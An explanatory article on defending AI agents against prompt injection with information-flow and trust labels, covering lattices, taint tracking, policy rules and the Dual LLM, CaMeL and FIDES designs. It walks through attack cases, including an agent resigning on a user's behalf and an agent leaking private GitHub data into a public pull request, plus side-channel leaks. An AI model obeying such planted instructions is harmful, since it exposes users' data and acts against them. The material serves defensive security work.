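# Information-flow and trust labels for agent protocol messages

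## Why would an agent need labels on the messages it receives?

Information-flow and trust labels are machine-readable tags on the data that an AI agent reads. A label records where a piece of data came from, how far to trust it or who may read it, and ordinary software checks the label before the agent acts. Developers use them to defend against prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in data such as a web page, email or bug report, and the agent's language model follows them. The labels also guard against accidents in which an agent passes private information to someone who has no right to it.

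An agent here is a program in which a language model chooses and calls tools to carry out a user's task. A tool is a function that does one job, such as searching a mailbox, reading a file or posting a comment.

### The agent loop

A language model on its own produces only text. It becomes an agent when a program around it treats some of that text as commands. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual cycle, called the agent loop. The program sends the model the user's request and a description of the available tools and their parameters. The model returns either an answer for the user or a request to call a tool, in a format that the program can parse. If the model requests a tool, the program runs it, appends the result to the conversation history and sends the whole history back to the model. The cycle repeats until the model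 returns an answer.

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarize recent emails about a project and send the summary to a manager. The first tool call fetches the emails, and the program that queries the model adds their full text to the history. The model then writes the summary, and a second tool call sends it. The program, not the model, runs these calls, and it can refuse any of them. It stores the history as a list of messages, each with a role (system, user, assistant or tool), but joins the list into a single string before every query.

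The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting an agent to tools that other people have written. A server offers tools or data, such as the files on a laptop, a company database or an online service. A client is the application that runs the agent, connects it to servers and executes the model's tool calls. In the specification, this application is the "host" and "client" means only the connector that the host opens to each server, but people often use "client" for both.

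The July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol, described in *Architecture* (2026), places most of the responsibility for security on the client side. The client enforces security policy, obtains the user's consent and combines what the servers return into one context. A server receives only the information it needs for its own job, and cannot read the whole conversation or look into other servers. Each request is self-contained, so the only information a server has about the data in a request is what the request carries. The standard covers only the exchange of messages, and the Model Context Protocol documentation leaves how to use the model and manage the context up to each application.

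### Instructions and data in one stream

Most software keeps commands apart from data. A programmer can write a database query with blanks in it, and the database will never interpret what a visitor types into those blanks as a command. Telephone networks once carried control signals and voices on the same line, so callers could operate a switch by whistling into the phone. Schneier on Security's *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) recounts how the networks were redesigned to move control signals to a separate channel, which became a standard in the 1980s.

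A language model takes all its input through one channel. It predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from all the text so far, including the user's request and the contents of every email, page and file that the agent has fetched. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter whose system tells a model to score CVs. One candidate has hidden a line in a CV telling the model to approve it for interview. The model receives the recruiter's instruction and the candidate's hidden line as the same kind of input.

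Developers tag each message with its role and train models to give the user's messages priority over tool results. According to *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026), this falls short because all the sources form one token sequence and pass through the same layers of the model, so the architecture does not strictly separate them. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that models judge who is speaking largely by how a passage sounds, even when its tag gives a different source. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) concludes that delimiters, role labels and written warnings are good practice but not a security boundary. The model has to interpret role labels along with the rest of the text, and it may do so wrongly. Information-flow control labels are instead meant for software that does not interpret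 the text.

The name "prompt injection" dates from 2022. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, recalls coining it by analogy with SQL injection, the attack in which database commands arrive disguised as data. David C agrees with Willison about the mechanism but thinks the analogy has become dangerous. Web developers who remember that parameterized queries removed the cause of SQL injection may expect an equivalent cure for language models, which may never come.

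OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attack that the company's automated attacker found against its browser agent. The attacker put an email in a user's inbox with instructions to send a resignation letter to the chief executive. When the user later asked the agent for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email, followed the instructions, and resigned on the user's behalf.

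Researchers staged that attack and many of the best-known ones. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, counted four research teams that broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July 2026. But by August, Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reported that criminals were building tools for indirect prompt injection too.

### The lethal trifecta

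According to the rule of thumb in Willison's essay, an agent becomes vulnerable to data theft when it has access to private data, reads content that an attacker could have written, and can send information out. Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". Removing any one of the three prevents the theft, because the attacker then has nothing worth stealing, no way to give the agent instructions, or no way to get the data out.

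The outward channel is the hardest to recognise. Any tool that makes a web request provides one, including a tool that loads an image, and so does a link for the user to click. A mailbox provides the untrusted content, since anyone can write to it. Willison lists more than a dozen products, from ChatGPT to Slack, in which researchers had found vulnerabilities of this kind, and notes that the vendors fixed nearly all of them promptly, usually by closing the outward channel. MCP makes that remedy less effective because it encourages users to combine tools from different makers, and no single vendor sees the combination or can repair it.

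The rule covers theft only. The resignation letter required no private data, just untrusted content and a tool that could send mail.

### The GitHub issue attack

GitHub is a website where programmers keep code in repositories, some public and some private. On a public repository, anyone can open an "issue", which is a bug report or a request, and the owner can accept a "pull request", which is a proposed change to the code. GitHub also provides an MCP server that lets an agent do all of this on a user's behalf.

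*GitHub MCP Exploited*, published by the security company Invariant Labs on 26 May 2025, shows how an outsider could turn this arrangement against the user. The researchers set up a demonstration account with several private repositories and one public one, a simple Pacman game. In the public repository, they opened an issue containing instructions for an agent. Then, as the user, they asked an ordinary client (Claude Desktop running Claude 4 Opus) to look at the open issues. The agent read the planted issue and followed its instructions. It fetched material from the private repositories and put it in a pull request on the public one, where anybody could read it. The leak included the names of private projects, the user's plan to move to South America and the user's salary.

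By default, Claude Desktop asks users to confirm each tool call, which might have stopped this. But Invariant Labs points out that many users choose "always allow" and stop watching.

No component had malfunctioned. The server returned the issue accurately, and the tool is meant to open pull requests. heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains that the agent could open the private repositories because it was working on the user's own account. All three parts of the trifecta had arrived through one server. Invariant Labs concluded that GitHub could not solve the problem by patching its server, because the fault lay in how the whole system let information move.

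That August, GitHub's MCP server began to scan tool calls involving public repositories for secrets such as access tokens. GitHub (2025) presented this as a way to cut off a common route for stolen credentials. The scan looks for text in the format of a credential. A salary or a plan to emigrate has no such format, so the scan would probably not have stopped the demonstration.

Invariant Labs proposed a different type of defense, which limits an agent to one repository per session. Software can enforce this rule by comparing the repository names in successive tool calls, without reading the issue. The rule would have stopped the attack, but it would also stop an honest user from copying a fix from one project to another.

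### Recognising attacks, or checking where data came from

Those two measures belong to different families of defence. One family tries to recognise the attack, either by training the model to ignore planted instructions or by filtering what goes in and out. Security people call this probabilistic because it works some percentage of the time, and that percentage has become very high. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports a public competition in which 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models and succeeded 8,648 times, about 3 per cent. All the models failed sometimes, at rates from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models do better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* cites Anthropic's system card of July 2026, which reports no successful attack on the browser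 agent in 129 test scenarios. On a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, the success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0 per cent, down from 5.5 per cent for the previous Opus model. A review of the system card for a later pair of models, *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, records a further improvement.

These numbers deserve to be taken seriously, and they make some of the older warnings about hopeless models look dated. Whether they are good enough depends on who is attacking. Someone who can send emails for nothing can keep trying. At a success rate of 0.5 per cent per attempt, and if attempts were independent, 200 of them would give a chance of

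1 − 0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

that at least one gets through. Real attempts are not independent (an attacker learns from failures, and a model may resist a whole class of attack every time), so the sum is only a rough guide. It does explain why Willison calls 95 per cent detection a failing grade in web security, where engineers expect to close a hole completely.

Improving agents through training also depends on having attacks to train on. OpenAI trained a model to invent injections against its browser agent, then trained the agent to resist the ones that worked. The company expects to keep repeating this process because it considers prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". However, *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports research in which agents trained on more injections became easier to hijack, and warns that a large collection may consist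 of the same attack repeated many times.

In the other family of defence, the client or a program beside it records where each piece of data came from and applies fixed rules about what may happen next, without judging the text. Security people call this deterministic because the same inputs always produce the same decision. David C recommends that designers focus on safeguards like these, which sit outside the model and limit what the system can do. David C also passes on the principle that while a model is processing information from some party, it should have no more privileges than that party has. A stranger who emails a company cannot use its payment system, so an agent reading the stranger's email should not be able to either, however persuasive the email is.

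*Information-flow control*, a 2026 account by Microsoft researchers, describes three steps. Software labels each piece of data on arrival, carries the labels over to whatever the agent derives from that data, and checks them before every tool call. The labels can rely on facts that an attacker doesn't control, such as whether a GitHub repository is public, even if the attacker wrote every word of the issue being read. The protection depends on accurate labels, and the rules also block some harmless tasks.

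Microsoft's researchers also argue that labels would be useful even if a model were immune to injection, because an agent can do by mistake anything it can do at a user's request. They describe an agent that replies to a user's unanswered emails. One email, from a colleague named Priya, contains a preview of the quarterly sales. In another, Marco, who is not cleared to see the figures, asks for them. An agent trying to be helpful might tell him. A filter that looks for attacks would not prevent this, because Marco's email is not an attack.

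Many products ask the user to approve each important step. Costa and colleagues warn that people tire of these prompts and approve them without thinking, and that attackers can persuade users to approve a step. Rules based on a message's origin could limit the prompts to the few cases that need them.

### Integrity, confidentiality and provenance

Integrity means how far one can trust a piece of data, which usually depends on who could have written or altered it. An unsigned note on an office noticeboard saying that the fire assembly point has moved has low integrity because anyone passing could have pinned it there. The same message in a locked display case has higher integrity because only the building manager has the key. A low-integrity note may still be true, but integrity concerns the opportunity to tamper, so software can assess it without understanding the note's subject.

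Confidentiality concerns who may read the data. Only the employee and the payroll office may read a payslip, and the same restriction applies when someone copies a figure from it into an email.

Confidentiality and integrity vary independently. Costa and colleagues contrast a search of a company database, whose results are confidential and trusted, with a search of the public web, whose results are neither. A stranger's letter to a doctor about a medical problem is confidential but untrusted. Prompt injection is a failure of integrity, in which data that anyone could have written steers an action. A leak is a failure of confidentiality. The GitHub attack involved both failures, because low-integrity text caused the agent to send highly confidential text to the public.

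Both judgements depend on provenance, the record of where data came from and what went into it. If an agent summarises six emails and one came from an unknown sender, software needs to know that before it uses the summary to make a decision, because the summary will read as smoothly as if all six had come from colleagues.

A client can easily keep part of this record because it can track which server answered each call, but it cannot observe the rest directly. In the GitHub attack, the planted issue and the private files came back over the same connection from the same server. The client could identify GitHub as the source of both, but it could determine which repository was open to strangers only through a separate request or from the message itself.

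## How are labels combined and checked, and what does that guarantee?

When an agent combines six emails into one summary, the client needs a rule for labelling the summary. Computer security has had such a rule since the 1970s, and designers of agent defences have adopted it almost unchanged.

### The label lattice

Early operating systems controlled who could open a file, but not what a program did with its contents. A program running for someone with top secret clearance could copy a top secret file into an unclassified one. *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (Denning, 1976) proposed giving every file, variable and user a security class and specifying which classes information may flow between. In the military case there are four classes, from unclassified to top secret, and information may stay at the same level or move up, but never down.

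Denning showed that, under a few mild assumptions, the classes form a lattice. Labels for agents use two parts of it. The first is the order, written ⊑, where A ⊑ B means that data labelled A may flow to a place labelled B. The order has to be transitive (if A may flow to B, and B to C, then A may flow to C), because otherwise a program could get around a ban on moving data from A to C by moving it through B.

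The other part is the join, written ⊔, which labels combined data. The join of two labels is the lowest label to which both may flow. A higher label would also be safe, but it would restrict the data more than necessary. The order in which data is combined doesn't affect the join, so a client can keep one running label and update it with each new message instead of remembering the label of every message it has received.

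The simplest lattices have two values:

public ⊑ secret, so public ⊔ secret = secret

trusted ⊑ untrusted, so trusted ⊔ untrusted = untrusted

"Higher" means "more restricted" here, which is why the integrity line can look upside down. *Language-Based Information-Flow Security* (Sabelfeld and Myers, 2003) credits Biba with noticing that integrity mirrors confidentiality. Confidentiality keeps information from reaching the wrong destinations and integrity keeps it from coming from the wrong sources, so the same label arithmetic works for both.

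A client can track trust and secrecy together as a pair. Trusted public data sits at the bottom of the combined lattice and untrusted secret data at the top. The company database search (trusted, secret) and the web search (untrusted, public) mentioned earlier sit between them, and neither is above the other. An agent that has done both searches gets the join of their labels, (untrusted, secret), which is the top. It then has two of the three parts of Willison's lethal trifecta, and only the outward channel is left to guard.

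Labels with only two values are crude for an office, where an email is secret from some colleagues and not from others, so Costa and colleagues also use sets of people as labels. A confidentiality label can list everyone who may read the data. The join of two such labels is the intersection of their lists, because only someone entitled to read all the inputs may read the result. An integrity label can list everyone who could have written the data, and its join is the union, because any of those people may have influenced the result. For example, if Alex and Priya can edit one document and Priya and Marco can edit another, all three could have influenced a summary of both. Combining data can therefore never add readers or remove possible writers.

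### Alex, Priya and Marco

Microsoft's researchers apply the reader sets to the agent that answers unanswered emails, here on behalf of a user called Alex. Priya's email with the sales preview has the readers {Alex, Priya}. Marco's email asking for the figures has the readers {Alex, Marco}. Once the agent has read both, anything it drafts has the label

{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}

Marco is not in the set, so the client holds the reply and asks Alex. If Priya had copied Marco in, the combined set would have been {Alex, Priya, Marco} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex, Marco}, and the client could have sent the reply without asking Alex.

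The software gets this right without being able to recognize a sales figure. For the same reason, it would hold a reply telling Marco only that Alex is in the office on Thursday. It would also hold a thank-you note to Priya, because the model had read Marco's email, which Priya has no right to read. The label records what was in the model's context when it wrote the draft, but not which parts ended up in the draft.

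### The taint-tracking loop

Costa and colleagues build this way of combining labels into the agent loop. Programmers call the technique taint tracking, since a label spreads to whatever the data influences. In one of their example tasks, the agent summarises the latest three emails and sends the summary to a colleague on Slack, a workplace chat service. With labels, the loop runs as follows.

1. The history contains only the developer's instructions and the user's request. Both are trusted and public by default, so the context label starts at the bottom of the lattice.
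2. The program sends the history to the model. Whatever the model returns receives the join of the labels of everything it was given. Here it returns a request to read three emails, and that request is still trusted and public.
3. Before running the call, the policy engine compares the labels on the call with the policy for that tool. Reading mail passes.
4. The tool runs. Its result receives the join of the labels on the call, on the arguments and on every stored item the tool may have read. Anyone could have written the emails, and only their correspondents may read them, so the result is untrusted and private.
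5. The program adds the result to the history and raises the context label to the join of the old label and the new one.
6. The loop returns to the model, which writes the summary and asks to send it. This request inherits the raised label, on the choice of tool as well as on each argument. The policy engine now has to decide whether an untrusted, private request may send a Slack message.

Giving the model's output the label of the whole history is deliberately pessimistic. A single email may have had no effect on the summary, but the loop has no way to tell, so it assumes that everything influenced everything. (Researchers are working on less strict methods, which try to find the inputs that mattered.)

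The loop also labels whatever a tool writes. If the agent saves a file after reading a stranger's email, the file is labeled untrusted, and that label applies again when a later task opens the file. Without this step, an attacker could strip the untrusted label from an instruction by getting the agent to write it down and read it back.

Nothing written in an email can change its label, but this guarantee depends on several assumptions. Costa and colleagues assume that the user, the developer's instructions and the tool descriptions are trustworthy, and that somebody has labelled the data correctly.

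In the formal version of the loop, a call that fails the check ends the run. In the tested version, the program sends the model a message that the policy blocked the call, and the model can try another way to finish the task. A client can also ask the user to decide.

### Two rules

Labels block nothing until a policy refers to them. Costa and colleagues set out two basic rules. The names used here come from *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, the Microsoft follow-up by Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026).

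The *trusted action* rule allows a consequential call, such as paying a bill or deleting a file, only if the call's label is trusted, meaning that the model had read nothing untrusted when it decided to make the call. The *permitted flow* rule allows a call that sends data only if every recipient, such as each person receiving an email or each member of a chat group, is allowed to read the data.

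A designer can apply either rule alone, require both, or accept a call that satisfies one of them. The table shows four cases in which an agent tries to send something.

| Case | Trusted action only | Permitted flow only | Both required | Either is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A web page tells the agent to email Alex's private files to a stranger | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| A web page tells the agent to post a false notice to Alex's team; the agent has read nothing private | Blocked | Allowed | Blocked | Allowed |
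| Alex asks the agent to send a private report to a new supplier; the agent has read nothing untrusted | Allowed | Blocked | Blocked | Allowed |
| Alex asks the agent to post a summary of a public web page to the team | Blocked | Allowed | Blocked | Allowed |

The policy engine treats the false notice and the honest summary the same in every column because it uses only their labels, which are identical.

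Permitted flow alone does not prevent prompt injection. An attacker can still steer the agent, but cannot use it to show people data they aren't allowed to see. The rule also does not cover calls that send nothing, so a planted instruction to empty the mailbox would go through. Trusted action blocks both the theft and the deletion, but it also blocks the legitimate summary. Requiring both rules is safest, but it blocks the private report even though Alex asked for it and no attacker was involved.

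Sending that report is an act of declassification, which means deliberately relaxing a confidentiality label. Offices do this routinely, and the danger is that an attacker will get the agent to do it. Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic, in *Enforcing Robust Declassification and Qualified Robustness*, call a release robust if attackers can influence neither what the system releases nor whether it releases anything. Their example is a program that copies a secret value to a public location if a flag is set. An attacker who can set the flag controls whether the secret is released, and one who can substitute a different secret controls what is released. If neither is possible, an attacker who interferes learns no more than one who only watches. A reviewer then only has to check whether the system's releases are acceptable when no attacker interferes.

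Under the trusted action rule, an agent's model has read nothing that an attacker could have written, so no attacker can have prompted it to release data. Kolluri and colleagues therefore accept either the trusted action rule or the permitted flow rule for tools that send data out, but require trusted action for other consequential tools. Costa and colleagues did much the same in their tests, accepting either rule for email and Slack messages. They also required calendar invitations to satisfy both rules. A message containing a link from an untrusted source failed the permitted flow check regardless of who would read it, because a link can itself carry data out.

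Under the either-or version, Alex's agent can send Marco the sales figures without asking Alex. If the client counts Priya and Marco as trusted writers because they are colleagues, the context stays trusted after the agent reads both emails, which satisfies the trusted action rule. Microsoft's sample policy for posting to a Teams channel works the same way. It allows the message if the context is trusted or if every member may read the content, and otherwise asks. Robust declassification doesn't prevent this leak because it protects against attackers, and Marco is only curious. To catch such accidents, a client must apply permitted flow regardless of trust, or treat the text of all emails as untrusted, whoever sent them.

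### What the checks guarantee

Costa and colleagues show that the loop can enforce explicit secrecy, a property that Schoepe, Balliu and colleagues defined in *Explicit Secrecy* to state precisely what taint tracking achieves. That question had received little study, although popular programming languages and phone-privacy tools relied on taint tracking.

The definition divides everything in storage into public and secret. Two states of the store, d₁ and d₂, are equivalent to an outsider, written d₁ =ᴸ d₂, if their public parts are the same. Now run the agent on d₁, and let g stand for the combined effect on the store of the steps it took. Explicit secrecy requires that, for every d₂,

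if d₁ =ᴸ d₂, then g(d₁) =ᴸ g(d₂)

If the same steps run on two stores that differ only in their secrets, the public parts must end up the same. If they do, none of those steps moved a secret into the public part.

The weakness is in the phrase "exactly the same steps". With different secrets the agent might have taken different steps, so an observer can learn about the secrets from the steps it took. Denning called this an implicit flow and gave the example `if a = 0 then b := 0`, where b starts out nonzero. Anyone who can read b afterwards knows whether a was zero, even if a was not zero and the program never assigned to b.

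An agent can leak information in the same way. For example, it might read a confidential test result and look up a cancer clinic's opening hours only if the result is bad. The request copies nothing from the result, but whoever runs the clinic's server can still infer something about it. A policy that treats lookups as harmless will allow the request. Kolluri and colleagues' policy treats all calls without consequences this way.

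Refusals can also leak secrets. Denning pointed out that a program might attempt a forbidden operation only when a secret had a certain value, so the program's owner could infer the secret from the record of failed attempts. *Causality Laundering* describes the equivalent leak in agents, where a refused call affects what the agent does next.

Timing is another channel, since an agent that takes longer to process a long confidential file reveals something about the file. Costa and colleagues exclude timing and network packet sizes from their model.

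The formal definition of explicit secrecy treats the tools' data as part of the store and the conversation as part of the steps. If the model reads a secret and types it into a public message, the words of that message are fixed, and replaying the steps with other secrets produces the same message. Read strictly, the definition allows this leak. In practice, the raised label on the history and the permitted flow rule together prevent it. Schoepe and colleagues warn that the strength of explicit secrecy depends on where a designer draws the line between data and control, and an agent's conversation is partly data and partly control.

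The same reasoning applies in reverse to integrity. Untrusted data cannot reach a protected action directly, though it may have some influence by other routes, such as the text of the agent's answer. In one test by Costa and colleagues, an attack planted a recommendation in travel data to make the agent tell the user that a place was "incredibly gorgeous and worth a visit". No tool call changed and no secret escaped, so the policy had nothing to block. The answer did keep its untrusted label, which a client could display beside it.

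A trusted label also doesn't mean that the agent is right. Sabelfeld and Myers observe that a system can damage the integrity of its data by computing the wrong thing, even with no attacker involved. A model that misreads Alex's request in a fully trusted context may pay the wrong supplier, and the label checks will allow the payment.

### Why not demand more?

Non-interference is the property that would cover implicit flows. It requires that changing the secrets changes nothing an outsider can observe. Because a language model's output varies from run to run, the definition for agents has to compare probabilities. *PACE* (2026) says that if two contexts differ only in a secret, no observer should be able to tell the resulting outgoing data apart by more than a small margin. The paper uses this as a yardstick and does not claim that its system meets it.

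It is hard to see how a useful agent could satisfy non-interference. Suppose Alex asks an agent to book a restaurant table on a free evening. The agent reads Alex's private calendar and books Thursday. With a different calendar it would have booked Friday, so the restaurant has learned something about Alex's week, and the agent has violated non-interference by doing what Alex asked. Costa and colleagues conclude that enforcing the property would amount to banning any call that may write somewhere public after any call that may have read something secret. Myers and colleagues had already observed that real software systems release some sensitive information as part of their proper functioning.

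Before an ordinary program runs, a compiler can read both branches of an "if" and prove that neither leaks. Sabelfeld and Myers explain that a monitor watching a single run cannot do this because it sees only the branch the program took. A language model has no written branches to inspect, and *Causality Laundering* (2026) aims only for explicit secrecy, arguing that the model's reasoning is opaque.

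Neither non-interference nor explicit secrecy strictly implies the other, as Schoepe and colleagues note, although non-interference is usually described as the stronger property. A program that prints a secret number if it is zero, and otherwise prints 0, always outputs 0 and so reveals nothing. A taint tracker would still object when the program prints the secret. Explicit secrecy therefore forbids some harmless actions, and it also misses some real leaks. For agents, forbidding harmless actions is the more pressing problem.

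### The label that only rises

Within a task, the context label can go up but never come down. Denning described early systems that worked this way, such as ADEPT-50, where a running program's class was the join of the classes of every file it had opened. The results of a computation ended up with more sensitive labels than necessary, which Sabelfeld and Myers call label creep. They judge that it made run-time labelling too restrictive to be generally useful. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) uses "label explosion" for the end state, in which every piece of data carries every label and the labels no longer distinguish one piece of data from another.

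An agent's list of permitted readers shrinks quickly because everything passes through one conversation. A phone app may keep the user's location in one variable without affecting the rest of the program. But once an agent has read two emails in Alex's inbox with no other correspondent in common, only Alex remains on the list, and the agent can't write to anyone else without permission. Order also matters, because the client lets the agent answer Priya before it opens Marco's email but stops the reply if the agent has read both.

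Costa and colleagues' measurements on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks, show the effect on integrity. They ran a basic agent, which puts every tool result straight into the history, with the policy checks off and then on. This comparison included no attacks, so every blocked task was legitimate. With OpenAI's GPT-4o, the share of tasks completed fell from 98.8 to 37.5 per cent in banking, from 93.3 to 20 per cent in Slack and from 75 to 37 per cent in the office suite. Travel tasks were not hurt (70 per cent without the checks, 73 with them), because most of them needed tools that the policy allowed in an untrusted context as long as no private data leaked.

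The model and the benchmark are both old now, but a better model would not have helped much. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoner, the basic agent under the same checks again completed 37.5 per cent of the banking tasks, and 17.1 per cent of the Slack tasks. Many banking tasks consist of opening a file, such as a bill, and doing what it says. Opening the file makes the context untrusted, and the trusted action rule then blocks the payment however capable the model is, because the bill's instructions come from someone else.

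Software developers have the same difficulty when they ask an agent to install a library by following its maker's online instructions. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* lists this among the legitimate tasks that conservative labels prevent. One remedy is to keep untrusted text out of the history by storing it in variables that the main model can pass around but not read. Another is to lower a label on purpose, but designers still lack principled rules for when this is safe, according to the survey *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026).

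## How can an agent finish a task that involves untrusted data?

The context label rises when the planning model reads data, so the simplest way to keep it low is to have the model work without reading the data. Many tasks allow this. For example, an agent can forward an email that its planning model has never seen. Tasks are harder when the next step depends on what the data contains.

### One model to plan and another to read

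In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed splitting an agent between two language models. The privileged model takes the user's request and can call tools, but never reads untrusted text. The quarantined model reads the untrusted text and has no tools, and the designer assumes an attacker may take it over at any moment. Ordinary software, which Willison calls the controller, runs the tools and carries data between the two models.

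Suppose a user asks for a summary of the latest email. The privileged model tells the controller to fetch the email and store it as $VAR1, then to have the quarantined model summarise $VAR1. The controller puts the email's text into that second request, stores the reply as $VAR2, and reports back only that the summary is ready. The privileged model then asks the controller to show $VAR2 to the user. It refers to the email and the summary only by variable name and never sees their text. If the email contains an order to delete the mailbox, only the quarantined model reads it, and that model cannot delete anything.

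Willison allowed one exception to the rule that the quarantined model's output never reaches the privileged model. If the quarantined model must choose from a fixed set of categories, the controller can check that the reply is one of them and pass it to the privileged model. FIDES, described below, builds on this exception.

Willison called the proposal "pretty bad" in the same post. It makes an assistant harder to build, and a single mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model undoes all the protection. An attacker could also bypass the protection by tricking the user. For example, a manipulated summary could tell the user to copy a block of scrambled text, which is really private data, and paste it into the attacker's website.

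### The wrong address

In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zürich described a gap in the pattern. Willison's *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025) explains it with their example. A user asks an agent to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and adds that Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. Without seeing the notes, the privileged model can plan to find them, extract the document's name and Bob's address, fetch the document and send it.

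The plan is correct, and an attacker can't alter it. But the quarantined model has to extract the address from the notes, and an attacker who has planted text there can make it return a different one. The agent then follows the user's plan exactly and sends the document to the attacker.

Control flow means which actions a program takes and in what order, and data flow means which values those actions receive. Dual LLM protects only the control flow. An attack on the data flow does not need a hidden instruction, as Girrens and Wang (2026) point out in *SPA*; an invoice with the wrong bank account is enough.

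### CaMeL turns the request into a program

The same researchers built CaMeL (CApabilities for MachinE Learning) to close this gap. The privileged model writes out the user's request as a program in a restricted version of Python, which the researchers chose because language models write Python well. Simplified, the program for Bob's document would look something like this:

```
notes    = find_latest_notes()
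title    = ask_quarantined("Which document did Bob want?", notes, Text)
address  = ask_quarantined("What is Bob's address?", notes, Email)
document = fetch_document(title)
send_email(to=address, attachment=document)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools. It also records which values each new value came from. Here `address` comes from `notes`, and the choice of `document` also depends on `notes`, through `title`.

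The interpreter also attaches tags, called capabilities, to every value. Their two main parts are Sources, which records where the value came from, and Readers, which lists who may read it (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026, *CaMeLoT*). Sources serves as an integrity label and Readers as a confidentiality label. Each tool can have a policy, a small Python function that the interpreter runs before the tool. The function receives the proposed call, its arguments and their capabilities, and returns "allow" or "deny" with a reason.

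Unlike the context label, CaMeL's tags apply to individual values, so reading the notes does not restrict values unrelated to the notes.

In Willison's example of a policy, the interpreter sends an email only if the recipient is trusted, and otherwise asks the user. That stops automatic sending to the attacker's address, but also to Bob's real one unless the user has already listed Bob as a contact, because both addresses would come from the same notes with the same tags. A better policy also checks the document's Readers, so the email goes out if Bob may already read the document, but not if the address isn't on the list. But people often ask for a document because they don't have access to it, and then the user still has to decide.

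Writing such policies is the difficult part. Willison quotes the researchers' admission that users must specify and maintain them, and is nervous about any scheme that asks ordinary users to think about security policy. Girrens and Wang note that CaMeL's policies can express rules that a simple comparison of labels cannot, but that the guarantee then depends on every tool's policy being correct and complete. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) states that there is no automatic way to derive the policies and that people differ in what they are willing to share.

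Splitting the models also improves privacy. The quarantined model's job is easier, so a small model on the user's own computer can do it. The company that runs the planning model then sees the request but none of the emails or files.

### FIDES hides only what would raise the label

FIDES (Flow Integrity Deterministic Enforcement System), a Microsoft design by Costa and colleagues, builds on the taint-tracking loop. Its planning model chooses one tool call at a time. After each call, the program compares the label on every field of the result with the current context label. If reading a field would raise the context label, the program stores that field in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The other fields go into the conversation as usual. Once the context is untrusted, the program stops hiding untrusted text because hiding it would gain nothing.

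In a list of bank transactions, for example, the model can see dates and amounts, but the subject lines, which strangers write, go into variables. One of the benchmark tasks asks the agent to change the user's password if a transaction looks suspicious. The model noticed a large payment, judged it suspicious from the amount alone and changed the password without reading a single subject line. The policy allowed this because the context was still trusted. (A payer chooses the amount as well as the subject, but it is hard to write an instruction in an amount.)

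The model can pass a variable to a tool without reading its contents. The program fills in the contents just before the call, and they keep their own label. A policy can therefore require the decision to send a message and the choice of recipient to be trusted, while allowing text from any source. If a user asks an agent to send the top three emails to a colleague on Slack, the basic loop breaks the trusted action rule. FIDES makes the same two calls, one to read the emails and one to send the message, but follows the rule by passing a variable in place of the text.

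When a task depends on the contents of a variable, the model has two tools. `inspect` puts the contents into the conversation and raises the context label accordingly. The other tool sends a question and some variables to a quarantined model and stores the answer in a new variable, so the agent can send a colleague a summary that its planning model has never read. An attacker can still ruin the summary, for instance by sending an email with instructions to leave it empty, unless the policy requires the message itself to be trusted.

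### Why a yes or no is safer than a sentence

The planning model can also specify the form of the quarantined model's answer in advance. The software then uses constrained decoding, which means that at each step it lets the model choose only among tokens that fit the form. A model restricted to yes or no can produce nothing else, whatever an email has told it to write. Costa and colleagues rank these forms by how much information they can carry:

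yes/no ⊑ a choice from a short list ⊑ free text

This order is a lattice, so FIDES can pair it with the security label and join both parts in the usual way. An untrusted yes/no then has a different label from an untrusted sentence, so a policy can accept the yes/no for a consequential action and refuse the sentence. Accepting the yes/no is an endorsement, because the policy treats untrusted data as good enough to act on.

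The argument for endorsing it is one of capacity. A yes/no answer carries one bit, and a choice among eight options carries three. Thirty characters of free text, drawn from the 95 printable characters on an English keyboard, can carry

30 × log₂ 95 ≈ 197 bits

which is ample room for a command. An attacker who completely controls the quarantined model can choose which of the permitted answers it gives, but cannot use the answer to suggest an action that the planning model had not thought of.

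Designers disagree about how much text from untrusted sources an agent can safely read. Willison, in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025), discusses a suggestion that a coding agent should see outside documentation only as a formal description, with method names of at most 30 characters, but wonders whether that is safe, since an inventive attacker might hide a destructive command in a method name. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) rules out free text altogether. Its quarantined agent may pass back only certain data types, such as integers, and the developer chooses which of them an application needs.

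Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026) stress in *APPA* that checking the form of an answer limits how much information gets through but does not make the answer true. The answer to "has the manager approved this invoice?" takes only one bit, but a wrong answer could be expensive. The decision to endorse an answer therefore has to depend on what the agent will do with it as well as on its length. Small answers also add up. An agent that asks twenty yes/no questions about one email has taken in twenty bits, and secrets can leak out bit by bit in the same way.

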